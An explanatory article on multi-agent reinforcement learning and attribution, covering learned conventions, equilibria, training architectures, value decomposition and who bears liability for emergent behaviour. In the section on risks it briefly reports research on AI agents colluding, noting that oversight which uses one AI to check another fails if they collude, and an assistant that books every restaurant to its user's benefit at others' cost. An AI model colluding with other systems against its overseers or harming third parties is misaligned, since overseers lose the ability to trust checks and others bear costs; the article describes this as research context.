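# Coordinated behaviour that no single agent designed: multi-agent reinforcement learning, decentralised machine learning and the problem of attribution

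## Decentralised learning systems and the problem of attribution

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn at once, by trial and reward, in a shared environment. Decentralised machine learning, a related field, trains a model across many computers or owners without one party holding all the data or directing every step. Both kinds of system can behave in ways that nobody specified. Attribution means tracing such behaviour back to the agents, training steps or people that produced it.

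In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) studied simulated robots that had learned to move around without bumping into each other. The reward covered only reaching the goal quickly and avoiding collisions. When two of these robots had to swap places, each passed the other on the right, although no line of code required this and the robots exchanged no messages. Each could observe the other's position and movement but not its goal. The robots still passed on the right after small shifts in starting position, but switched sides after larger shifts that made the other side the shorter path. Their behaviour did not quite match the human rule, since two robots of different size and speed passed on the left. Chen and colleagues attributed the choice of side largely to chance in training, which came from the random numbers the learning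 started with and the random practice cases that followed.

If such robots delivered parcels in an office corridor, a visitor would reasonably assume that someone had programmed them to keep right.

### Agents, policies and gradient steps

An agent is a program that observes something, chooses actions and may learn from the results. A corridor robot observes its own position, speed and goal, plus the position, speed and size of a nearby robot. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, that turns its observations into an action, which for this robot is a velocity. The reward is a number the designer assigns to each outcome, high for reaching the goal and negative for crashing. The agent is trained to maximise its total reward over time, usually with less weight given to later rewards.

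Most current policies are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on their parameters: a long list of numbers, written θ, that training adjusts. In a gradient step, the training program works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the expected total reward J(θ). It then moves all of them a little in the direction that helps:

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

where α sets the size of the move. Training repeats this a great many times. (The corridor robots use a variation. Their network estimates how good a situation is, the gradient steps shrink the error of that estimate, and the robot takes the velocity that leads to the best-rated situation.) At no point does anyone write "keep right" into θ, and a person who read through the numbers afterwards would not find it there in any obvious form.

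### Games, equilibria and partial observation

The standard model of several agents in a changing world is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. It consists of:

- a set of n agents and a set S of states that the world can be in
- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ and a reward function Rᵢ
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agents take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s
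- a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards

At each step, all the agents observe the state and act simultaneously. Their joint action changes the state, and each agent receives its own reward. With a single agent, this is the Markov decision process of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which "the best policy" has a clear meaning. When there are more agents, the best policy for each is defined only once the behaviour of the others is specified.

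The usual way out is the Nash equilibrium. Write πᵢ for agent i's policy, π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone else, and Uᵢ for agent i's expected total reward. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a discounted stochastic game with finitely many states and actions always has such an equilibrium, but it may have more than one. For two equal robots in a corridor, "both keep right" and "both keep left" are both equilibria. In these terms, a convention is the selection of one equilibrium out of several. The reward is the same on either side, so something as arbitrary as a random starting point could determine which one the robots adopt.

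Real agents seldom observe the whole state. In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent receives its own, possibly noisy, observations, and its policy depends on its past observations and actions. If all the agents also receive the same reward (R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ), the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which describes a team whose members each have partial information.

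*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of two rescuers. A victim is behind the left door or the right door with equal probability. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time, and must pick a door without talking to the other. The team scores 10 if both pick the victim's door and −10 if both pick the empty one, and it is penalised if they pick different doors. Two "left" signals together would make the left door about 94% likely to be the victim's, but neither rescuer has both signals.

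Suppose the penalty for splitting up is also 10. If each rescuer follows their own signal, both find the victim 64% of the time, both go the wrong way 4% of the time and they split up 32% of the time, for an average score of 6.4 − 0.4 − 3.2 = 2.8. If both go left whatever the signal, the average is 0. But "always left" is also a Nash equilibrium, because even a rescuer who gets a "right" signal does better by going left if they know their partner always goes left. Their expected score is −6 for going left and −10 for going right.

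When agents share a reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but Garrido-Merchán notes that most equilibria are not the best joint policy. A team can therefore settle into a stable joint policy that is bad for every member and that no member can improve by changing its own behaviour alone. Anyone who later examines the agents one at a time will find that each was doing the best it could given what the others were doing.

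### What "decentralised" can mean

People use "decentralised" to mean three different things. Training is decentralised when no single party holds all the experience and makes all the updates. Acting is decentralised when each running agent chooses its actions based on its own observations. Ownership is decentralised when different people or companies control the agents.

In practice, a system can be decentralised in its training, action or ownership without being decentralised in all three. One laboratory trained the corridor robots and gave each a copy of the same network, so only their action was decentralised. Hospitals that jointly train a diagnostic model without pooling their patient records have decentralised training and ownership, but may all run the same model. The pricing programs of competing shops are usually separate in all three respects. Surveys of multi-agent reinforcement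 learning classify systems mainly by how the agents train and act, with less coverage of who owns them.

Attribution also depends heavily on who owns the agents, though. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent; in the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules; and in the third, agents meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority. The available controls, and the people who can use them, change from tier to tier. The available evidence should change too. An insurer that runs its own claims-processing agents can read every log, while a company whose agent deals with strangers online can read only its own half of the exchange.

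### Coordination, communication, agreement and collusion

Coordination is dependence between agents' actions that changes the joint result. It can occur without communication or agreement. Communication is a narrower concept, in which one agent's action carries information into another agent's observations. In an agreement, each party settles on a course of action on condition that the others do the same. Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents or their owners at the expense of others, or that breaks the rules the agents were given.

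The corridor robots coordinated without communicating or making an agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains how this can happen. Two decisions can become correlated only if information reaches the systems that make them, but that information can come from a common cause as well as from a message. The robots' common cause was the network that both of them ran. An investigator therefore cannot rule out coordination because there were no messages, or infer an agreement from matching behaviour alone.

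Lawyers and economists usually use "collusion" to mean secret cooperation against a third party, and call it explicit or tacit depending on whether the parties communicate. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this definition applies neatly to software. It is hard to attribute an intent to collude to a simple trading program, existing law may not cover what the program does, and communication between programs can look nothing like human communication. The best-known difficult case is pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating. Hammond and colleagues also widen the term to include unwanted cooperation between agents on the same side.

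### Three questions of attribution

Suppose a robot that keeps right collides with another supplier's robot that keeps left. The moves of both robots caused the crash, and the random numbers at the start of their separate training runs may explain why those moves clashed. Neither fact settles which company should pay. Attribution therefore requires asking separately what caused the crash, why the robots behaved incompatibly, and who is liable.

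The usual test of whether an agent's action caused an outcome is counterfactual, meaning that it compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) bases its account of responsibility on this test. The simplest form of the test fails easily. If two robots park in front of a fire exit and either one would have blocked it, removing one leaves the exit blocked, so by this test neither robot caused the blockage. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing autonomous systems, adds two more difficult cases. Another cause may have produced the outcome before an agent's command could take effect, or the harm may come from an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt. On that account, responsibility comes in degrees, and a method that always attributes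 an outcome to a single agent will often mislead.

**What in training produced the disposition?** In the corridor case, unusually, the researchers could intervene. Chen and colleagues trained two policies from the same initial network, adding a small penalty whenever another robot was on a particular side, and they switched that side between runs. One policy learned to keep left and the other to keep right. Since both runs started from the same network, the penalty must have made the difference. This is good causal evidence, but it requires training again, which is expensive for a large model and may be impossible when the training was spread over many owners.

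This question is easy to confuse with credit assignment, which means working out, during training, how much each agent's action contributed to a shared reward. The two are connected because mistakes in credit assignment can create habits that someone has to investigate months later. While several agents learn at once, it is often unclear whose action caused a good or bad result, and an agent rewarded for its partner's good move can acquire a habit from it.

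Hammond and colleagues see two legal gaps. First, liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, perhaps nobody is liable, even when only one agent was involved. Second, even when each agent has a responsible owner, a court must still divide liability for the harm among the owners. The existing doctrine of joint and several liability helps with this by letting the victim claim the full amount from any one owner, but only once the law has settled who is responsible for each agent.

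*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves, within a formal model of groups of humans and AI agents, that once the agents' autonomy passes a computable threshold, it is no longer guaranteed that anyone had both enough causal involvement and enough knowledge to bear meaningful responsibility. Looking for such a person may then not work, but legislators can decide in advance who will answer for outcomes that no particular person caused. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to corporate law, which holds the firm liable as a single entity and does not pass the liability down to individual employees.

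### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues argue that agents can produce disastrous results together even when each is capable and faithful to the person it acts for, which makes their interaction a safety problem. When they wrote this in early 2025, developers were testing their systems almost entirely one at a time. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

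Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective. To demonstrate it, researchers fine-tuned two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different traffic rules. One learned the US rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. On a simulated two-lane road, the pair blocked an ambulance in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for a pair without the fine-tuning. Because the researchers chose rules that clash and reduced driving to a few discrete moves, the results show that such a failure can happen but are little guide to how often it would.

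They define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone. One of their examples is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If many people used such assistants, the restaurants would be booked up by people who never came. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. It worries safety researchers in particular because several schemes for overseeing advanced AI use one system to check another, which fails if the two collude.

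More capable agents should miscoordinate less, since they will be better at communicating and at predicting each other. Hammond and colleagues don't expect the same improvement for conflict and collusion, which may get worse as agents become more capable because these problems come from the agents' objectives.

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors behind the three failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, multi-agent security, and emergent agency. Emergent agency means that a group acquires capabilities or goals that no member has. For example, a termite colony builds a mound that a single termite may be unable to build, and the goal of building a mound is useful for predicting what the colony will do but not what any one termite will do. Passing on the right is emergent behaviour in a weaker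 sense, because treating the pair of robots as having a goal would not improve predictions of what they do. Hammond and colleagues concede that their discussion of emergent agency is speculative. It is the only risk factor for which they offer no case study, and the closest example they cite is a 2014 swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central coordination.

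## How surveys classify the architectures

Surveys of multi-agent reinforcement learning classify systems largely by their information structure, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes as who knows what during training and during execution, when the trained agents act. The information structure also limits what an investigator can find later, because nobody can log information they never received. Designers may keep far less than they could.

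### Central control, shared training and separate learning

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes a system by its agents, its controller (if any) and its learning algorithm, and lists what each receives at every step. The algorithm is separate from the agents because it needs the reward to adjust their policies, whereas an agent can act without ever receiving a reward.

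In centralised training and execution (CTE), a single controller receives the observations of all the agents and chooses all their actions. This turns the task into an ordinary single-agent problem with many more possible actions. Ten robots with five moves each have 5¹⁰ joint moves, or almost ten million, so the approach scales badly. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, used one central agent to control all its units. The controller can keep a single log of every observation and action in order, which an investigator could use to replay a decision in full. It would make little sense to ask which robot was at fault, because the controller chose every action.

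Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the most common class. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm receives every agent's observations and actions, the joint reward and sometimes the true state of the world. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Some CTDE methods learn a value for the whole team and split it into one part per agent, while others train a shared critic to evaluate each agent's policy. The developer can keep a complete record of training and rerun joint situations in the simulator. After deployment, each agent can log only what it observes and does, so someone must collect the logs and align their timestamps to reconstruct the agents' joint behaviour.

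In decentralised training and execution (DTE), each agent has its own learning algorithm, which receives that agent's observations and actions and the joint reward. Designers need DTE when agents must learn during use, with no training phase beforehand. Each agent's log shows when the team did well or badly, but not what the other agents were doing. Since the policies may keep changing, an investigator would also need dated copies of each one. Amato notes that DTE methods usually assume that all the agents run the same algorithm and update at the same moments on the same data. Someone has to arrange that, so a system that its developers call decentralised may still have an organiser with central records.

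### Agents that talk only to their neighbours

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) reviews a further class, in which there is no central controller and each agent exchanges information with its neighbours over a network whose links may change. The agents can have different, private rewards, and together they try to maximise the average. This class suits sensor networks and power grids.

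One of the methods they describe, QD-learning, shows how a neighbour's information enters an agent's learning. Agent i keeps an estimate Qⁱ(s, a) of how good it is to take joint action a in state s. After each step it updates the estimate:

Qⁱ(s, a) ← Qⁱ(s, a) + αδⁱ − β Σⱼ [Qⁱ(s, a) − Qʲ(s, a)]

Here δⁱ is the error in the agent's estimate, measured against its own latest experience, and the sum runs over its current neighbours j. The α term moves the estimate towards the agent's experience, and the β term moves it towards its neighbours' estimates. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the estimates provably converge to the correct values under standard conditions on α and β.

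An agent's experience can change the behaviour of another agent several links away, even if the two never exchange a message. Each agent can log its observations, its actions and the messages it sends and receives. To trace a habit to its origin, an investigator would have to follow those messages from link to link, and every number in them already combines the experience of several agents.

### Groups of language-model agents

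Most groups of language-model agents do not learn together. Developers take trained models and write rules for which agents communicate with each other. Amato places systems such as AutoGen and MetaGPT close to the centralised methods, because their agents share all their information and follow a protocol that people wrote. The useful distinctions between such groups concern how communication between the agents is arranged.

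In the first common layout, an orchestrator divides a task, passes the parts to subagents and collects their results. The orchestrator's transcript can include every assignment and report, but if a subagent returns only a summary, its intermediate steps are lost unless the developer stores them separately.

Peers talk to each other directly, with no agent in charge. Amato describes RoCo, a robot system in which the agents speak in turn and each receives what the others have said, producing a single readable conversation. A central motion planner then carries out the agreed plan, so RoCo is only partly a system of peers. If peers talk in pairs instead, the record is spread over many private exchanges.

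Agents with a shared workspace read and change common files, a task list or a message board, and may never address each other. If each agent writes under its own identity, the edit history shows who changed what and when, but not who read an entry and acted on it, unless the system also logs reads.

How a system's agents are organised can matter more than the choice of model. Amato reports an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of 1,642 execution traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The frameworks failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, and the largest share of failures came from how developers had organised the system. Some researchers train language models as a team, treating the prompt as the observation and the whole reply as the action. The standard classes still apply to these systems.

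| Architecture | What the agents share in training | What an agent acts on | Record that can exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully central (CTE) | Everything | The controller's orders | One complete log of every decision |
| CTDE | Everything, sometimes including the true state | Its own history | A complete training log, then a partial log per agent |
| Fully decentralised (DTE) | Only the joint reward | Its own history | A partial log per agent throughout |
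| Networked | Estimates or other data, between neighbours | Its own observations and neighbours' messages | Partial logs and the messages on each link |
| Orchestrator with subagents | Usually no joint training | The orchestrator's instructions | Assignments and reports in one transcript |
| Peers | Usually no joint training | Messages from other agents | One conversation, or many private ones |
| Shared workspace | Usually no joint training | The current contents of the workspace | A history of edits |

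### From rewards to information

The early surveys classified systems by how the agents' goals related to one another. Zhang and colleagues' broader 2019 survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divides settings into fully cooperative, fully competitive and mixed, a division taken partly from a 2008 survey by Busoniu and colleagues. It also treats information structure as one of four basic difficulties for theory, alongside unclear learning goals, the number of agents, and non-stationarity, which means that each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning too.

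A survey by Gronauer and Diepold followed in 2022. Engineers still cite it for the idea of centralised training, as *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) does. In 2024 Amato published two introductions. One covers cooperative learning as a whole, and the other, *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), covers only the most popular class of methods. Both concern teams with a shared goal. For a broader treatment, Amato recommends the 2024 textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer.

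The division by training and execution is now standard. Donatus, Ter and Udekwe (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, apply the three main classes, which they call "coordination models", to traffic lights and vehicle fleets. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, mentions the same classes but sorts 29 papers by how the agents communicate: with everyone, through traces in the environment, selectively, along a graph, or according to roles. Wittner finds no method best for every problem. Wittner's scheme helps an investigator see where to look for messages, although messages that agents have learned to send are often hard for people to interpret.

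The labels are not fully standardised. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018) applies "fully decentralized" to agents that exchange information with neighbours. Amato would call those agents "distributed" or "networked", because they need communication that DTE rules out.

Surveys and studies also disagree about parameter sharing, in which all the agents use and train a single network. Amato counts it as CTDE because the shared network is a central component. The corridor robots that learned to keep right are a CTDE system by that rule. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) classify some methods with shared networks as decentralised training in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026)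 uses "centralized training" to mean only that the agents share one network.

The Multi-Agent Transformer is another example. It picks the agents' actions one at a time, basing each on all the agents' observations and the actions already picked. Researchers often describe it as a CTDE method, but Amato argues that these dependencies require central execution. An investigator who relied on the CTDE label would expect scattered logs where a complete one could exist, so it is safer to check what data moved between which machines.

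Attribution is largely absent from these classifications. The four difficulties in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* all concern learning, and so do most of the challenges that Donatus and colleagues emphasise: scale, non-stationarity, credit assignment, limits on communication and the gap between simulation and real traffic. Amato largely excludes the risks of interacting AI systems, saying that nobody seems to have formulated them in terms of multi-agent reinforcement learning.

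Credit assignment comes closest to attribution. Amato describes LLM-MCA, a method in which a language model reads the observations, actions and rewards of a training episode and gives each agent a numerical credit for each step. Agents trained on these credits outperformed agents trained with several standard methods. This is good evidence that the credits help agents learn, but weaker evidence that they identify what caused a particular outcome, which an investigator would need to know.

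### The cost of planning for a team

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (journal version 2002) that no efficient method can, in general, compute the best joint policy in advance, which a designer might want to do to avoid surprises. They studied the Dec-POMDP, which models a team with a shared reward and private observations. The problem was to decide whether any joint policy earns an expected total reward of at least K within T steps, where T is smaller than the number of states.

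This question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer could check a correctly guessed solution in exponential time, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of these. No algorithm can therefore answer the question in polynomial time, and any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. With a single agent, the question takes polynomial time if the agent observes the full state. If the agent observes only part of the state, the known exact methods take exponential time.

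By Amato's method of counting, an agent with two actions and two possible observations can have 31 different observation histories over five steps. It therefore has 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion. Two such agents have 2⁶² joint policies, and one more step raises this to 2¹²⁶. The number of policies only partly explains the difficulty. A central controller has even more to choose from, but it can summarise everything so far in one belief about the state and plan backwards from the last step. In a team, an agent's best action also depends on what its partner would do after observations that the agent never receives, so a planner has to choose their policies together.

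Bernstein and colleagues proved the result by turning a tiling puzzle into a team task. Two agents each see one position on an enormous grid and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's position. They lose a point if the two tiles break the puzzle's rules. They can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid, so deciding whether a perfect joint policy exists means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

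Some teams are much easier to plan for. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of problem whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to polynomial time, including some in which the agents work towards a goal without affecting each other's observations or progress. Adding communication did not lower the worst-case complexity of any class the paper considered. Free, instant and noiseless messages would in effect turn the team into a single agent, but in the paper's model sending a message can carry a penalty. Garrido-Merchán notes that if the task has no final step, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

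These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, and a team can learn to do well without being optimal. They help explain why engineers train teams instead of calculating their behaviour. They also mean that investigators usually cannot work out what the best possible team would have done and compare the actual team with it.

### The price of decentralisation

Bhustali and colleagues obtained such a benchmark by simulating systems small enough that they could compute a near-optimal central plan. Each main system had four components that wear out and one agent per component. At each step an agent could do nothing, inspect its component or repair it, and inspections were sometimes wrong. A system failure cost three times as much as repairing all four components. The researchers varied how many components had to work, from all four (a series system) to any one of them (a parallel system).

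They defined the price of decentralisation as

Δ = (C − C*) / C* × 100%

where C is the expected cost under the agents' policies and C* is the cost of the best central plan, which they approximated with a planning program called SARSOP. They trained nine algorithms from the three standard classes, ten times each, and used the best run of each.

On average, the learned policies cost 0.3% more than the central plan in the series system and 10.3% more in the parallel one. For the two systems in between, the published costs imply an increase of about 2% when three components are needed and about 6% when two are needed. The learned policies did far better than a tuned inspection and repair schedule, which cost 39% more than the central plan in the parallel system.

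Redundancy makes coordination harder because each agent's best action then depends on what the others do. If all four components must work, each agent should maintain its own component. If one working component is enough, a repair is wasted when another agent has already kept the system safe, but the system fails if every agent leaves the repair to the others.

The 10.3% average includes an algorithm called DCMAC, which the study itself lists under centralised execution; without it, the average is 10.9%. DCMAC's agents share all their information but choose their actions separately, and they still lost 6.8% in the parallel system, so sharing information did not eliminate the loss. Two fully central learners came within 1% of the central plan in that system, which suggests that most of the loss came from splitting up the decision. When three components had to work, however, the central learners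 did slightly worse than the decentralised average, so the gap in that case probably reflects imperfect learning. Using the best of ten runs also makes algorithms that often fail look better than they are. Because the method needs a near-optimal central plan, it cannot measure the loss from decentralisation in systems much larger than these.

The best decentralised policy in the parallel system came from a CTDE method and cost 6.3% more than the central plan. Two agents did all the repairs, while the other two let their more expensive components fail. The first agent repaired its component every five steps from step 7 and the second every five steps from step 4, although neither could observe the time or the condition of the other's component. Neither agent inspected its component, so its estimate of the component's condition worsened along a fixed path until its policy triggered a repair.

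A manager with only the repair log would see a staggered rota that nobody had written. The manager could explain the timing of each repair from the policies and the agents' estimates, but would need the training record to find out why those two agents had taken on the work.

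## How agents learn to act together: separate learning and joint training

The four maintenance agents that Bhustali and colleagues simulated divided up the repairs by adjusting to one another during training. The climbing game, a much smaller example, shows how this adjustment works and how it can go wrong. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the game, in which two agents each pick one of three actions at the same time. One agent picks the row of the table, the other the column, and both receive the payoff in that cell.

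| | Column action 1 | Column action 2 | Column action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row action 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row action 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row action 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The joint action (1, 1), in which both agents pick action 1, gives them 11, the highest payoff available. If one agent picks action 1 and the other picks action 2, both lose 30. Only (1, 1) and (2, 2) are Nash equilibria. At (3, 3), the row player could raise the payoff from 5 to 6 by switching to action 2. The agents have the same goal, and only the payoff table is hidden from them, so they have to learn about it by playing. A person who could read the table would pick (1, 1) straight away.

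### Learning separately

Q-learning is one of the simplest reinforcement learning rules. The agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward that each action a brings. After taking an action and receiving a reward r, it updates the estimate for that action:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1 and the estimate for action 1 starts at 0, a reward of −30 lowers it to −3, and a reward of 11 the next time raises it to −1.6. When the state of the world can change, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The r in the formula then becomes r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), which adds the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. Economists have used the same rule to simulate competing pricing programs.

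The agent also has to explore, since it learns nothing about actions it never takes. Claus and Boutilier had their agents choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T). When the "temperature" T is high, the choice is almost random. As T falls, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate more often.

In independent learning, each agent applies this rule to its own actions and rewards and treats its partner as part of the environment. Early in training the partner acts almost at random, so the row player's three actions earn these averages:

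- action 1: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
- action 2: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67
- action 3: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67

The column player's averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore come to prefer action 3. They both need to choose action 1 to get the best result, but it looks like the worst choice to the row player. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the good action as "shadowed" by the penalties for failing to coordinate on it.

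Suppose the column player picks action 1 with probability p and otherwise picks evenly between the other two. Action 1 is then worth 26p − 15 to the row player, and action 3 is worth 2.5 − 2.5p. Action 1 becomes the row player's best choice only once p exceeds about 61%. The corresponding threshold for the column player is about 65%. Neither agent therefore does best by choosing action 1 until the other already chooses it most of the time.

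### A moving target

Claus and Boutilier's learners moved from (3, 3) to (2, 2). Once the column player had mostly settled on action 3, the row player's actions 1, 2 and 3 yielded 0, 6 and 5, so continued exploration made action 2 look better. After the row player switched, the column player's actions yielded −30, 7 and 6, and it moved to action 2 as well. Their shared payoff had risen from 5 to 6 to 7, and it stayed there. To reach 11, both agents would have to switch to action 1 together, because they would receive −30 if either switched alone.

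During this climb, the true value of the row player's action 2 rose from −5.67 to 6 and then to 7 because the partner's behaviour changed, while the payoff table stayed the same. This is an example of non-stationarity. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the correct values assumes a single agent in a world with fixed rules, so it does not cover this case.

Claus and Boutilier proved a weaker result for repeated games with shared payoffs. Independent learners reach an equilibrium with probability 1 if they keep trying every action, shrink their step sizes at a suitable rate and gradually reduce their exploration. The theorem does not guarantee that they reach the best equilibrium, and Claus and Boutilier doubted its practical value in complicated games. As exploration declines, each further step towards an equilibrium takes longer to discover.

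Many current systems replace the table of estimates with a neural network and adjust the policy directly. The standard independent method is independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO). As *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) sets out, each agent has its own policy and its own value function, a second network that estimates how much reward to expect from the current observation. The difference between how well an action turned out and what the value function predicted is the action's advantage, A. The agent then adjusts its policy to increase

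min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

averaged over recent experience, where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping ρ to a narrow band around 1 removes the incentive to change the policy much in one update. This may also help the other agents, whose environment then changes more slowly, but it does nothing to lift the shadow over action 1.

### How early chance fixes a convention

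The climbing game has one best joint action. When a game has several, the agents have to settle on the same one. Claus and Boutilier tested this with a game that gave a reward of 10 if two agents picked the same one of two actions and 0 if they did not. With a partner who chooses at random, each action has an average reward of 5, so at first an agent has no reason to favour either.

A few lucky matches are enough to change that. If they raise an agent's estimate for the first action, the agent picks that action more often, which makes it a better choice for the partner too. The partner's shift then strengthens the original preference. Over 100 trials, each convention arose about half the time. The estimate for the chosen action approached 10 and the other fell towards 0, so the trained agents had a clear preference but kept no record of the early luck that produced it. The corridor robots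 that learned to keep right probably developed the habit through a similar feedback loop.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that agents trained together usually develop conventions that are efficient but arbitrary, and that tend to fail when an unfamiliar agent joins.

Agents are less likely to reach a good convention by chance when mistakes carry a large penalty. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, two joint actions yielded 10, a safe one yielded 2, and mixing up the two better ones incurred a penalty. With a penalty of 100, each action that could yield 10 averages −30 against a random partner, while the safe action averages 0.67. Agents then settled on the safe option almost every time. They found one of the better conventions more often when the penalty was smaller.

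### Knowing the payoffs without using them

An obvious remedy is to let each agent observe its partner's actions. Claus and Boutilier's "joint action learners" kept a payoff estimate for every combination of actions and counted the partner's past choices. In the climbing game, such an agent can learn that (1, 1) yields 11. But it rates its own action 1 by averaging that row's payoffs, weighted by how often its partner has chosen each action. Against a random partner, this average is again −6.33. These agents did only slightly better than independent learners.

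Claus and Boutilier got better results by changing how the agents explored. In the game with the penalty, agents gave extra weight to actions that would bring a high reward if the partner made the matching choice. Agents that combined this optimism with their beliefs about the partner reached one of the two best joint actions every time. Agents that used optimism alone did badly, because the two joint actions were equally good and nothing led both agents to aim for the same one.

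### Splitting the team's value: VDN and QMIX

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is another way to use joint information. Value decomposition methods combine one value per agent into a value for the team. *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes the two best-known versions.

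Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the agents' values together:

Q_total(a₁, a₂) = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂)

Training compares the sum with the team's reward and passes the error back to every agent's network, which is a form of credit assignment. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest value. It doesn't need to consult the others, because the sum is largest when each of its terms is largest.

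The climbing game shows the price of this simplicity. Suppose the program has sampled all nine joint actions equally often and finds the additive values with the smallest total squared error. The fitted value of a cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average, which here is −3.44. For (1, 1) this gives −6.33 − 6.33 + 3.44 = −9.22. The full set of fitted values is:

| | Column action 1 | Column action 2 | Column action 3 |
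|---|---|---|---|
| **Row action 1** | −9.22 | −10.56 | 0.78 |
| **Row action 2** | −8.56 | −9.89 | 1.44 |
| **Row action 3** | −1.22 | −2.56 | 8.78 |

The highest fitted value is at (3, 3), so both agents pick action 3 and receive 5. The fitted value for that cell is too high, while the value for the joint action that gives 11 is among the lowest. The fit is poor because the reward in this game depends on the combination of the two actions, and an additive value has no term for that combination.

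*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found the same problem with neural networks in a many-agent version of the game. Most of the tested ways of splitting the value misranked the best joint action, probably because giving that action's components a large negative value reduced the total error across all the other combinations. A network that learned the undivided joint value also failed, because there were too many joint actions to learn within the training time.

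QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network f, which takes the agents' values and the true state s of the world:

Q_total = f(Q₁(a₁), …, Qₙ(aₙ); s), where ∂Q_total/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The condition makes the mixer monotonic, meaning that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. Each agent can therefore still choose alone by picking the action it values most. The mixer is used only in training, so agents do not need the true state when they act.

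QMIX can represent some teamwork that VDN cannot. Suppose two agents earn a reward of 1 for opening a door, which opens only if both push. No sum of the two agents' values can produce 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the four combinations of actions, but a mixer that takes the smaller value can. QMIX cannot represent a situation in which the ranking of one agent's actions reverses depending on what another agent does at the same moment. In the climbing game, for example, action 1 is the row player's best choice if the column player picks action 1 and its worst if the column player picks action 2.

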